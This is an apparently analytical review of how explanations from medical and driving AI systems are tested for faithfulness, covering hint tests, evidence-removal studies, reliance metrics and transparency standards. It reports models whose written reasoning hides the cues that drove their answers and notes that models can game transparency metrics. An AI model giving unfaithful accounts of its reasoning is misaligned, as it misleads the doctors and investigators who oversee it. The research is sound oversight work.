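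Better statistics may not help if the records contain too little information. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* trained models on data from 33,779 intensive care patients to predict how severe a patient's illness would be 6 to 18 hours later. Adding the doses of fluids and vasopressors barely improved the predictions. The models may have failed to use this information, or clinicians' doses may differ too little to show which work better.

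Gottesman and colleagues still support using the records, but recommend studying policies that stay close to what clinicians already do and checking how many patients an estimate actually depends on. They also want clinicians to examine the policy and the measurements it uses, because numbers alone can't establish that the records contain everything relevant. This is a problem for replacing explanations with tests, because before a trial, when the danger to patients is hardest to judge, researchers may need to understand the policy to decide whether a trial would be ethical.

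### What an average leaves out

The Tempe investigators couldn't have learned from a low crash rate why Uber's system kept changing its classification of the woman in the road. An average can also hide harm to some people when others benefit. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), on a tool for primary care in Africa, reports that risks in the clinician's original notes were fully removed in 118 encounters, or 8%. But it warns that clinicians did not adopt harmful and beneficial advice equally.

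Defenders of testing can reply that drug trials don't explain why a particular patient had a bad reaction either, yet doctors still prescribe the drugs and investigate such reactions separately. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, independent reviewers examined the 27 hospitalisations and six deaths and found no causal link to AI Consult. Such a review depends on good records of what happened, so a hospital that tests results still has to keep them.

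Software changes faster than drugs do. The trial stopped enrolling patients in July 2025, and its results were published almost a year later. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* names GPT-4o as the model tested. Penda designed AI Consult so that it can easily switch to another model, but the trial's results may not hold for that model. Hospitals also differ, so a system trained at one with strict controls on antibiotics may perform poorly at one without them. The usual reply is to keep measuring after deployment and to test again at each new site. That is practical for common errors, but a hospital can't repeat a trial of nearly 10,000 patients for every update.

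Rare disasters are even harder to test for. Suppose human drivers caused one death per 100 million miles. A robotaxi fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 57% chance of driving 56.7 million miles without a death, so doing so would prove little. The count could also have to start again with a new software version.

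Researchers can count more frequent events instead, such as airbag deployments on the road. For future trials in primary care, Epocrates suggests combining several outcomes or measuring the process of care. These substitutes help only if they track the harm that matters. AI Consult led to better notes, for example, but it is uncertain whether better notes mean less harm to patients.

Another objection is that a less accurate model might do patients more good if doctors understood it better and knew when to overrule it. A trial of doctors working with the model would detect this benefit, even though tests of the model alone would miss it. Agweyu and colleagues tested that combination, including the short reason that accompanies each alert. Their trial can't separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the warning, but another trial could by showing the reason to only half of the officers.

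## How transparency is measured

A trial of AI Consult could show whether the reasons attached to its alerts help patients, but not whether those reasons are what made the model raise the alerts. Liu, Bai and colleagues recommend metrics of transparency for AI agents, but people use that phrase for four kinds of measurement. Some metrics test whether an explanation states what caused a decision, and some test what readers can do after seeing it. Standards bodies rate the records and explanations that a product provides, and outside researchers count what its developer publishes. An agent can easily do well on one of these measurements and badly on another. For example, a company might publish a long safety report about an agent whose stated reasons are false.

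### Testing the explanation

Researchers can plant a hint and see whether the model admits to using it. They ask a question, then ask it again with a cue added, such as a note that a senior colleague favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it:

$$\text{admission rate}=\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer in which the reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

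If a hint changes 40 answers and the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those cases, the disclosure rate is 25%. Models often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so researchers also need to know how many answers would have changed without the hint. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a review by Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), credits Turpin and colleagues with showing in 2023 that cues can influence an answer without appearing in the explanation.

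Another test deletes one step of the written reasoning and has the model answer again. If $a$ is the answer with all $n$ steps and $a_{-i}$ is the answer without step $i$, then

$$\text{share of causal steps}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[a_{-i}\neq a\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't. Afolabi and colleagues have used this test on medical questions. As Jiang and colleagues point out, an unchanged answer is ambiguous. The model may have ignored the step, or another step may contain the same information.

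### Right answers and wrong reasons

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, deleted facts from the question instead of steps from the reasoning. They gave six language models 150 medical board-exam questions from MedQA, each describing a patient and offering five answers. The models wrote out their reasoning, listed the clinical concepts that mattered most and chose an answer. The researchers then calculated three scores.

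For the Explanation Stability Index (ESI), they asked each question ten times. They converted each piece of reasoning into an embedding $e$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the similarity of all 45 pairs:

$$\text{ESI}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j),\qquad n=10$$

For the Causal Faithfulness Score (CFS), they removed each cited concept from the question in turn and asked again. The score is the share of cited concepts $C$ whose removal changed the answer $A$:

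$$\text{CFS}=\frac{\left|\{c\in C: A(q\setminus c)\neq A(q)\}\right|}{|C|}$$

The Perturbation Stability Score is the share of reworded questions that got the same answer as the original question. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question three times without changing the clinical details.

One question concerned a newborn girl with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited five concepts. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the facial features, but changed when they removed the heart defect. Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the faithfulness score was 0.60. Two of those three removals were of DiGeorge syndrome itself and the hormone deficiency it causes. These are conclusions rather than findings in the case, so it is unclear what text the researchers removed for them.

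| Model | Accuracy | Stability of reasoning | Causal faithfulness | Same answer after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

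Overall, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. Correct answers had an average faithfulness score of 0.212 (95% confidence interval 0.194 to 0.230), compared with 0.398 (0.358 to 0.439) for incorrect ones. Incorrect answers scored higher in all six models, although the difference for OpenBioLLM could be due to chance. Scores also tended to be lower on questions that a model answered more consistently. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language.

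A less alarming explanation is that exam cases often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. If a model uses all of them, removing one leaves enough to reach the same answer, and the test counts that clue as unused. A model with low confidence in its answer may change it after any small edit and is also more likely to be wrong. A model that picked at random among the five options would change its answer after 80% of removals and score 0.80, more than twice the score of any of the six models.

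Bolla and colleagues describe no test that removes a detail the model didn't cite, which would be the obvious control. Their rewording test is a rough substitute. Three models changed their answers no more often after a cited concept was removed than after harmless rewording: OpenBioLLM (28% after removal, 51% after rewording), GLM (28% and 30%) and MiniMax (13% and 14%). The other three models changed their answers more often after a removal than after rewording, which is some evidence that they used the concepts they cited.

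The paper also reports that pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts (the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on either). When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its own lists overlapped by only 3% to 13%, even though its reasoning stayed similar in meaning. Much of the mismatch between models may therefore come from wording, such as "heart defect" in one list and "cardiac anomaly" in another, rather than from different reasoning.

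Bolla and colleagues say their method tests behaviour and doesn't reveal a model's internal workings, and they recommend using the scores for screening, not certification. DeepSeek's stability is 0.66 in one table and 0.59 in another, so some of their figures need checking. Their study gives good reason not to treat a correct answer as proof that the stated reasons are faithful, but it is much weaker evidence that correct answers come with less faithful reasons than incorrect ones.

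### What clinical reasoning rubrics leave out

Rubrics measure the quality of written reasoning, which is easier than finding out whether the model used that reasoning. Jiang and colleagues compared existing rubrics and tests, some for medical trainees and some for language models, with six parts of clinical reasoning and found that none covered all six. The existing tools work reasonably well for assessing how a model sums up a patient's problem and weighs possible diagnoses and treatments.

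Existing tools are weaker on reasoning over time. TIMER-Eval checks whether a model keeps events in order, but not whether it recognises that a later record replaces an earlier one, as when a specialist withdraws a diagnosis. MamaBench changes one detail that should change the diagnosis, but only in short cases about mothers and children. Other tools check whether a model reports a "possible" diagnosis as possible, but none scores whether its uncertainty changes as it should when new results arrive. Faithfulness is covered least well. The review found only one clinical test of it, by Afolabi and colleagues. Like the test by Bolla and colleagues, it uses multiple-choice questions, and neither shows whether a model's reasons are faithful when it writes a free-text plan from years of records.

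A rubric's total score can also hide serious safety failures. According to the review, Ismail and colleagues found that models met 80% to 90% of simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the most safety-critical ones. Jiang and colleagues therefore want a missed safety-critical item to cap the total, no matter how many minor items the answer covers.

They also want researchers to correct agreement between graders for chance, with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

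$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If two judges each mark 90% of criteria as met, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. The review cites an audit of 21 judge models in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

The same researchers have since drafted their own rubric, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses* (2026). It scores seven areas from 1 to 5 and flags safety-critical errors separately. They haven't yet tested whether raters agree on the scores or whether the rubric is useful in practice, and they warn that a high score is not direct evidence of how the model reached its answer.

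### What readers do with an explanation

People who understand an agent should be able to predict what it will do, so researchers test understanding by showing one group past decisions with explanations and another group the same decisions without them. Both groups then predict the agent's action in new situations, and the score is the difference in their accuracy. The second group is essential because people can guess correctly without understanding the agent. For example, if a dosing agent recommended no steroid on 80% of days, someone who had learned nothing could be right 80% of the time by always guessing "no steroid". A prediction test could have checked whether the students who tried PolicyExplainer understood its answers.

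But a doctor may correctly predict a bad dose and still accept it. Other metrics therefore measure appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This can fail in two ways:

$$\text{over-reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong advice followed}}{\text{all wrong advice}},\qquad \text{under-reliance}=\frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{all right advice}}$$

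Suppose an AI advises a doctor on 100 cases and is right in 80. Whenever the doctor rejects wrong advice, she makes the right decision herself. The table shows what might happen when the AI adds an explanation.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 10 | 15 |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 75% |
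| Cases in which the doctor agrees with the AI | 82 | 91 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 81 |

The explanation led the doctor to accept four more pieces of good advice and five more pieces of bad advice, so she made one more mistake overall. A company that measured only agreement would report this as an improvement of nine points.

The result also depends on the AI's own accuracy, $p$. With the explanation, the doctor follows right advice 5 percentage points more often and wrong advice 25 points more often. Her accuracy therefore changes by

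$$0.05\,p-0.25\,(1-p)$$

This is negative when $p$ is below about 83% and positive above it. If the AI were right in 90 cases instead of 80, the same explanation would lead to two more correct decisions. A hospital that updates its model therefore can't assume that last year's reliance study still holds, even if the explanations look the same.

### Scores from simulated users

Studies with real doctors or safety drivers are slow and expensive, so some researchers simulate the people who would read the explanations. *HCI-EDM* (2026), a preprint, describes a system that explains an agent's decision by citing similar past episodes and their performance scores. In 120 simulated delivery-planning episodes, its explanations received an average trust score of 4.62 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for chain-of-thought explanations, and took 20.7 seconds to assess instead of 42.3.

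The overseers were all simulated, using models built to give explanations higher trust scores for quantitative evidence and lower scores for speculation. *HCI-EDM*'s explanations include numbers by design, so its higher trust score largely reflects these scoring rules. The preprint says that the results don't validate the system for human users, and calls for studies with real operators.

The preprint also reports a Transparency Index of 91%, compared with 43% for chain of thought. It defines the index in one place as a rating from 1 to 5 of how complete a stored trace is, and in another as the share of explanations that a reader can verify by inspecting the cited episodes. The second definition favours a system designed to cite episodes. The long-term memory also keeps only episodes that met a performance threshold, so an overseer might see three successes with a strategy and never learn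 that it had failed ten times.

### Levels for a product

IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has a standard for rating the transparency of a whole product. *IEEE P7001* (2021) describes a draft of the standard, which defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that suits the person receiving it. Since people need different things, the draft has separate scales for users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 to 5, and to reach a level, a system must demonstrably have the property required for that level.

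For users of a robot, level 1 transparency requires only a manual. Level 2 requires an interactive visualisation, and levels 3 and 4 require answers to "why" and "what if" questions. For accident investigators, level 1 requires a recording device, level 2 a purpose-built data logger, and level 3 a logger that meets an existing standard. At level 4, the logger must also record the reasons for high-level decisions. The investigators' levels are cumulative, but a designer can offer users the visualisation without the manual.

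AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022) includes automated vehicles and medical diagnosis systems in its scope. Under the draft, a product complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a driving agent with a good manual but no data recorder could qualify. *IEEE P7001* therefore calls a bare claim of compliance misleading and recommends that assessors report all five levels.

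Assessors also can't easily verify that a system's explanations are true by checking whether it has an explanation feature. A car that answers "why did you brake?" may seem to meet level 3 for users even if its answers are false. Assessors would need tests like those with planted hints to tell whether the answers are true.

### Counting what developers disclose

Disclosure indexes measure how much a developer tells the public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of one such index, covers 45 fields of information for each of 30 agents, drawn from public sources and comments from developers. The simplest score is the share of fields with any information, which was 83% overall (1,123 of 1,350) but only 44% for safety (105 of 240). Ten agents provided detailed traces with visible reasoning. Only four had a safety document about the agent itself rather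 than the underlying model.

A hospital or transport authority can learn little about its own suppliers from the index, because it excludes agents built for a single field. The index also measures openness rather than safety, so a developer's public statement that nobody outside the company has tested its agent counts as disclosed information.

Changes from year to year can also mislead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the average score on another index, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies may have become more secretive, but such averages also change when the questions or the companies covered change. Staufer and colleagues substantially changed the questions and selection rules for their own index after its 2024 edition, so the raw totals from the two editions aren't comparable.

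### Whether one overall score makes sense

To give a hospital a single score for choosing between two dosing agents, someone has to decide how much each part counts, and the answer depends on the use. In the invented example, if following wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the explanation raises total harm from 38 units to 49. If rejecting right advice is three times as harmful, the explanation lowers total harm from 34 units to 27. A single score is defensible for one decision when the relative harms are stated in advance, but not as a general measure of transparency. Averaging faithfulness with disclosure would be worse, since a company could offset false explanations by publishing more documents.

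A single score also gives developers a clear target, but every metric described here can improve without making a system easier to understand. A model can learn to say it used every hint, including those it ignored, so researchers should also count false admissions. Stock phrases make reasoning look stable, and an agent that always takes the same action is easy to predict. Developers can fill the fields of a disclosure index with vague sentences. Training an agent on a score makes such misleading gains more likely, as happened with Alpamayo-R1's reasoning reward.

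### What would validate these metrics

Researchers could test faithfulness metrics on models whose reasons they already know. They could build one dosing model that relies on blood glucose and another that relies on the patient's sex, then have both give glucose as the reason. A good metric should score the first model much higher. The test should also remove details that neither model uses and include cases with several clues to the same answer, because the Causal Faithfulness Score is hardest to interpret under those conditions.

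A metric that passed would still need a trial with clinicians or safety drivers. An independent team could randomly assign participants to explanations with high or low scores, include some wrong advice, and record over-reliance, under-reliance and correct decisions. If high-scoring explanations didn't lead to better decisions, a hospital would have little reason to choose a product by that score, although an investigator might still find the score useful.

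Measuring the two reliance rates separately also makes such a trial practical. By the same approximation used for treatment failures, detecting the invented rise in over-reliance from 50% to 75% would take about 60 decisions about wrong advice in each group, while detecting the fall in correct decisions from 82% to 81% would take about 24,000 decisions in each. Both figures assume that decisions are independent. A real trial would need more because each doctor makes many decisions.

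Researchers could validate the IEEE levels for investigators by staging simulated crashes with known causes. They would give some teams records that meet level 2 and others records that meet level 4, then compare how often each group found the cause.

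## Whether medical explanations reflect how the model decided

A language model can explain an answer in detail but leave out what led to it. Researchers first showed this on general questions, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one always had the same letter. The early chatbots GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter on the next question too, even when it was wrong. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for the wrong answer. The biases Turpin and colleagues planted lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

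In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried a more obvious hint, such as "the answer is C". The models usually chose the hinted answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a separate study by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 7%, so the rate depends on both the test and the model.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. They found that it combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

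### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation without testing it, though they accept that it is useful for communication and monitoring. If a model halves a drug dose and writes that the patient's kidneys are failing, for example, they would want a test of whether the kidney failure led the model to change the dose. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects how the model decided.

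- Causal relevance means that each step matters to the conclusion. If the model still halves the dose when researchers change the step to "the kidneys are healthy", the step did nothing.
- Causal dependence means that the conclusion comes from the written reasoning and not from something else, such as a note in the prompt suggesting half the dose.
- Completeness means that the reasoning includes every critical factor. If the patient's age also counted, the text has to mention it, but it needn't describe every calculation in the network.
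- Soundness means that the steps meet the proper standards, such as logic or the law.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three conditions. A model that misunderstands kidney disease and accurately reports its mistaken reasoning has given a faithful account of a bad decision. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness isn't strictly required, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. An accurate record of unsound reasoning would be very useful to an accident investigator.

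Models can also fail these conditions while getting the answer right. In one example, a model calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Anyone who followed the written steps would not reach the model's answer.

### Why the text and the computation differ

A language model does many calculations at once but writes one word at a time. To divide 24 by 3, it may simultaneously recall the answer as a fact, recognise 24 from the eight times table and work out the quotient. Its explanation will usually describe only one of these routes. If researchers block one route, another can take over.

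Training has only partly closed the gap between the explanations models give and how they reach their answers. Tanneru and colleagues penalised inconsistent explanations, but on complex problems the models often went back to giving plausible reasons that hadn't caused their answers.

Much of this evidence comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B. Also, a model's explanation isn't necessarily false just because the model processes information in parallel. A doctor can leave most of what she considered out of a letter and still name the finding that decided the diagnosis.

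### How much research depends on faithful reasoning

Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, dated from April 2024 to June 2025. They counted 217 (21.7%) whose central claims would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful, for instance because the researchers diagnosed a model's errors by reading its chain of thought. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers, or 40%) and in autonomous systems (14 of 37, or 38%).

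The overall figure is probably too high. Barez and colleagues also classified 100 papers by hand and excluded ten that GPT-4o had counted. At its overall rate, GPT-4o would have counted about 22 papers in a sample of that size, so nearly half of the papers it counted may not belong. Most of the ten used reasoning text in a method, such as a training reward, without claiming that it explained anything. The medical and autonomous-systems papers went through extra checks, but there are few of them, so the 95% confidence interval for the medical share is wide, from about 26% to 56%.

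### Removing evidence and planting hints

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 board-exam questions from MedQA. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and quoted the words in the question that supported each reason. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. They call this removing a reasoning step, although they edited the question and not the reasoning.

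In another experiment, researchers added a hint to the question, a line that named a wrong option as the correct answer. A program then searched the explanations for phrases that acknowledged the hint.

| Model | Removals that changed the answer | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 10% | 91% | 26% | 0% |
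| Claude 4.1 Opus | 12% | 89% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 87% | 13% | 0% |

So only about one cited step in ten was individually causal. Afolabi and colleagues add that removals helped more often than they hurt, which would suggest that the models didn't rely on the evidence they cited. Their own figures point the other way. For ChatGPT-5, removals turned 5% of right answers wrong and 31% of wrong answers right. But the model had 92 right answers to lose and only 8 wrong ones to correct, so removals cost about 4.6 right answers and gained about 2.5. If $a$ is the original accuracy, $d$ the share of right answers damaged and $r$ the share of wrong answers rescued, then

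$$\text{accuracy after removal}=a(1-d)+(1-a)\,r$$

This gives about 90% for ChatGPT-5, down from 92%; 78% for Claude, down from 86%; and 83% for Gemini, down from 89%. (The paper's text lists Claude's loss as one percentage point, but its table shows eight, which matches this calculation.) The cited evidence therefore mattered to some extent, although most single removals changed nothing.

The hint results are more worrying. Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. When the hint was correct, none of the three models mentioned it. The prompt asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, and the program may have missed subtle acknowledgements, so the true rates of acknowledgement could be somewhat higher.

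In a hospital, a wrong hint might be a referral letter with a mistaken diagnosis of pneumonia. If the model repeats the diagnosis and cites the patient's cough and fever, the doctor may take this for an independent second opinion.

An older method of biasing the models had almost no effect. Afolabi and colleagues gave them three worked examples in which the correct option was always B, much as Turpin and colleagues had done. On questions where B was wrong, the models chose it at most 2% of the time. Newer models may be less susceptible to this bias, or MedQA questions may be easy enough for them to answer without relying on the pattern.

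### A question about mountain sickness

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. One question asked which of four drugs prevents acute mountain sickness: acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin or diltiazem. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, reasoned that acetazolamide treats and prevents altitude sickness, and correctly chose it.

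The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness, which develops in people who live at high altitude for years. In its new reasoning, Llama wrote that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness", discussed treatment for the acute illness, and chose acetazolamide again. Doctors have also used acetazolamide for the chronic illness, so the answer is defensible even though the reasoning is about the wrong illness.

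Xu and colleagues made similar changes throughout, such as reversing the severity of an illness, negating a symptom or changing the patient's age or sex. They checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the change and whether the answer differed. The table covers 10,615 responses from the 11 models whose reasoning they had stored.

| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the change | 7.6% | 2.9% |
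| Reasoning didn't mention the change | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The paper treats the 72.9% figure as its main evidence that the reasoning is "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. The paper doesn't claim that the reasoning is unfaithful, which would require the text to misdescribe what did drive the answer. It also accepts that decorative reasoning may still help a reader check the answer.

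That figure doesn't even show that the reasoning is decorative. Llama's text may accurately describe a misreading, because both its answer and its reasoning treated the question as being about the acute illness. A good explanation can also leave out a change that makes no difference. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and never both thought that an edit had clearly changed the right answer.

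The cases with a different answer are better evidence. They make up 19.5% of all cases, and the reasoning refers to the edit in only about 15% of them (2.9% of all cases). The models ran with random variation turned off, so the edit probably caused the different answer. This comparison is close to what the hint tests measure, and the 15% rate is lower than Chen and colleagues found for either of their models.

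The clinicians also judged 75 changed answers, and both considered ten of them harmful to patients. In one of the ten, an edit to the patient's demographic details led a model to treat a case that looked like sepsis as non-urgent.

Xu and colleagues also edited the reasoning itself. They cut it short, deleted a step, changed a number, inserted an irrelevant remark or swapped two steps, then had the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero. The models could still read the question and write new steps to replace the missing ones, so this isn't strong evidence that their answers didn't depend on the reasoning. Some edits were also very mild. An irrelevant remark shouldn't change a sound answer, and the altered number could be just a step's label.

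Most of the models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For the three commercial ones, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers stored only the answers, so they couldn't check whether the reasoning mentioned the edits. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason ignored the edit in both its reasoning and its answer in 50.9% of cases, one of the lowest rates. But in another 35.8% of cases, its answer changed and its reasoning didn't mention the edit.

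### When written reasoning lowers accuracy

If a model's written reasoning had no effect on its answer, asking for that reasoning should not change accuracy. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared 95 models with and without step-by-step reasoning on 87 tasks, such as diagnosis and extracting information. The texts came from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages.

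Of the 95 models, 82 (86.3%) scored lower with reasoning than without it. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6, while weaker models tended to lose more. The 13 models that improved gained at most 2.2 points. Losses were larger when the reasoning was longer, even though Wu and colleagues tested the models with and without reasoning on the same items. Losses were smaller when the reasoning covered more of the medical concepts in the patient's text.

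The study didn't test faithfulness, but it complicates the idea that reasoning is decorative. Text that makes answers worse is affecting them. Xu and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 12.1 points lower with reasoning than without, although the median difference across nine open models was only 0.4 points. They take this as evidence that the models don't need the reasoning, which is fair, but Llama's result also suggests that it doesn't ignore what it writes. (Some of the loss in both studies may have a duller cause, such as models failing to give their final answer in the required form.)

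For a hospital, this weakens the usual argument for written reasoning, which is that it makes the model more accurate and easier to check. On these tasks, doctors would give up some accuracy for an explanation that might not reflect how the model decided.

### Objections to the tests

As Barez and colleagues report, Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests overstate unfaithfulness, because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint leads a model to check option C against the patient's symptoms, and C fits. That check may have determined the answer even though the hint doesn't appear in the text. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. That is true, but a hospital still wouldn't know how much of the measured failure is real.

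The objection is weaker for the wrong hints in the study by Afolabi and colleagues. Without a hint, the models answered about nine in ten questions correctly, so checking the symptoms independently would usually have led them to reject the hinted option.

Redundant evidence, which also made the results of Bolla and colleagues harder to interpret, is a bigger problem for the finding that only one step in ten is causal. One question describes a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, whose correct diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. When Afolabi and colleagues blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still mentioned several hospital admissions for bacterial infections. The edit removed almost no information, so an unchanged answer couldn't show whether the model had used the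 infections. Afolabi and colleagues recommend removing several pieces of evidence at once in future tests.

Edited reasoning also differs from anything the model would write itself. If researchers cut out a step and the answer changes, the odd text may have caused the change rather than the missing step, and Barez and colleagues consider telling these apart an open problem. Blanking out a phrase in a patient's history could have the same effect. Afolabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of blanking behaved much like other ways of hiding text, but they don't rule the problem out. However, the problem matters most when many answers change, and in these medical tests most stayed the same.

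The strongest reason for optimism is that exam questions may be too easy to show whether a model's explanations reflect how it decided. Korbak and colleagues argue that models have to write out some of their steps when a task is too hard to do internally. A model that gets nine in ten board-exam questions right may not need to write anything to answer them, but it might for a patient with four illnesses and ten years of records. However, tasks from real records aren't necessarily hard, and reasoning seldom helped on the ones Wu and colleagues used.

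Models' written reasoning can also be unfaithful on hard tasks. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models solving difficult competition mathematics sometimes wrote nonsensical steps and still reached the right answer. Pfau and colleagues trained models that could solve some extra problems when they wrote meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, because the filler allowed more computation. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to test faithfulness task by task.

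Some researchers think that unfaithful reasoning can still be worth reading. A model might recognise a case from its training data and then justify the diagnosis with textbook medicine. The doctor can check that justification against the patient, and if it holds up, it supports the diagnosis regardless of how the model reached it. But the justification won't help the doctor work out why the model failed on another patient.

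### Tests that could settle the question

Afolabi and colleagues tested commercial models from 2025, which their developers have since replaced. The exam questions are also public, so the models may have memorised some. Besides the lack of tests on free-text plans, Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that traced a model's internal activity to check whether its stated reasons led to its answer.

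A better experiment would use current models and de-identified hospital records that had never been public. The model would read a patient's whole record and write a treatment plan with its reasons. Researchers would then change one fact, such as a kidney test result several documents back, and ask for a new plan. Clinicians would decide beforehand which changes should alter the plan.

As controls, researchers would need to run the unchanged record several times to see how much plans vary by chance, change facts that shouldn't matter, and remove every mention of a finding instead of just one. The main result would be how often the changed fact appears in the reasoning when changing it alters the plan. To estimate a rate near 50% to within five percentage points, they would need about 385 altered plans. If one edit in five changed the plan, roughly the rate Xu and colleagues found for answers,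 that would take nearly 2,000 edited records.

That would show whether the reasons mention what mattered, but not whether the model used them. To test that, researchers could take the reasoning the model wrote for the edited record, attach it to the original record and ask the model for a plan. The reasoning would contradict the record on one point, but because the model wrote all of it, it would be closer to the model's usual output than reasoning with a part removed. If the plan followed the attached reasoning, the text would be determining the decision. If it followed the record, the model could decide without relying on the text.

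If a model's weights are available, researchers could also alter the internal activity linked to a written step and see whether the plan changes. Barez and colleagues warn that such methods take substantial resources, work poorly on large models and can change more than the researcher intends. Only the developer, or someone it gives access to, could run them on a closed commercial model.

If the model's reasoning nearly always mentioned the decisive fact, and the plan changed to match when researchers swapped in different reasoning, doctors could use the reasoning to find out why a plan was wrong. If the reasoning mentioned the fact but the plan stayed the same after the swap, the reasoning would still be a useful report of what mattered, but correcting a mistake in it wouldn't correct the plan.

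## Whether driving explanations match what the vehicle does

A driving explanation is easier to check than a medical one because the model's decision is a path, usually a list of points the car should reach at set times. Suppose the model outputs "I slow for the cyclist" when the car is travelling at 10 metres per second. Its planned points, one per second, should then get closer together, with gaps of, for example, 9, 8 and then 7 metres. If the gaps all stay at 10 metres, the plan contradicts the explanation. A short program can run this check on thousands of decisions without an expert.

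As with Alpamayo-R1, the explanation and the path may agree only because both depend on the same camera images. An engineer can test this by keeping the images of a red light the same and changing the text from "I stop for the red light" to "the light is green, I continue". If the car still stops, the text didn't cause it to stop.

Whether a car's explanatory text influences its path matters after a crash. If the car runs a red light and generates text stating that the light was green, an investigator will probably conclude that the car misread the light. But if the text has no influence on the path, the component that plans the path may have failed for some other reason.

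### How much a sentence reveals about a path

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Same, Act Differently*, measured how well the planned paths of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 can be predicted from its explanations. They gave a separate language model only the explanations from 1,181 recorded driving clips and had it predict whether each planned path would come to a stop within 6.4 seconds. It was right 84.3% of the time. Always guessing that the car would keep moving would have been right 75.5% of the time, because only 24.5% of the paths stopped. The explanations did add information, since the path stopped in 63.6% of cases when the language model predicted a stop, compared with 5.8% when it predicted that the car would continue.

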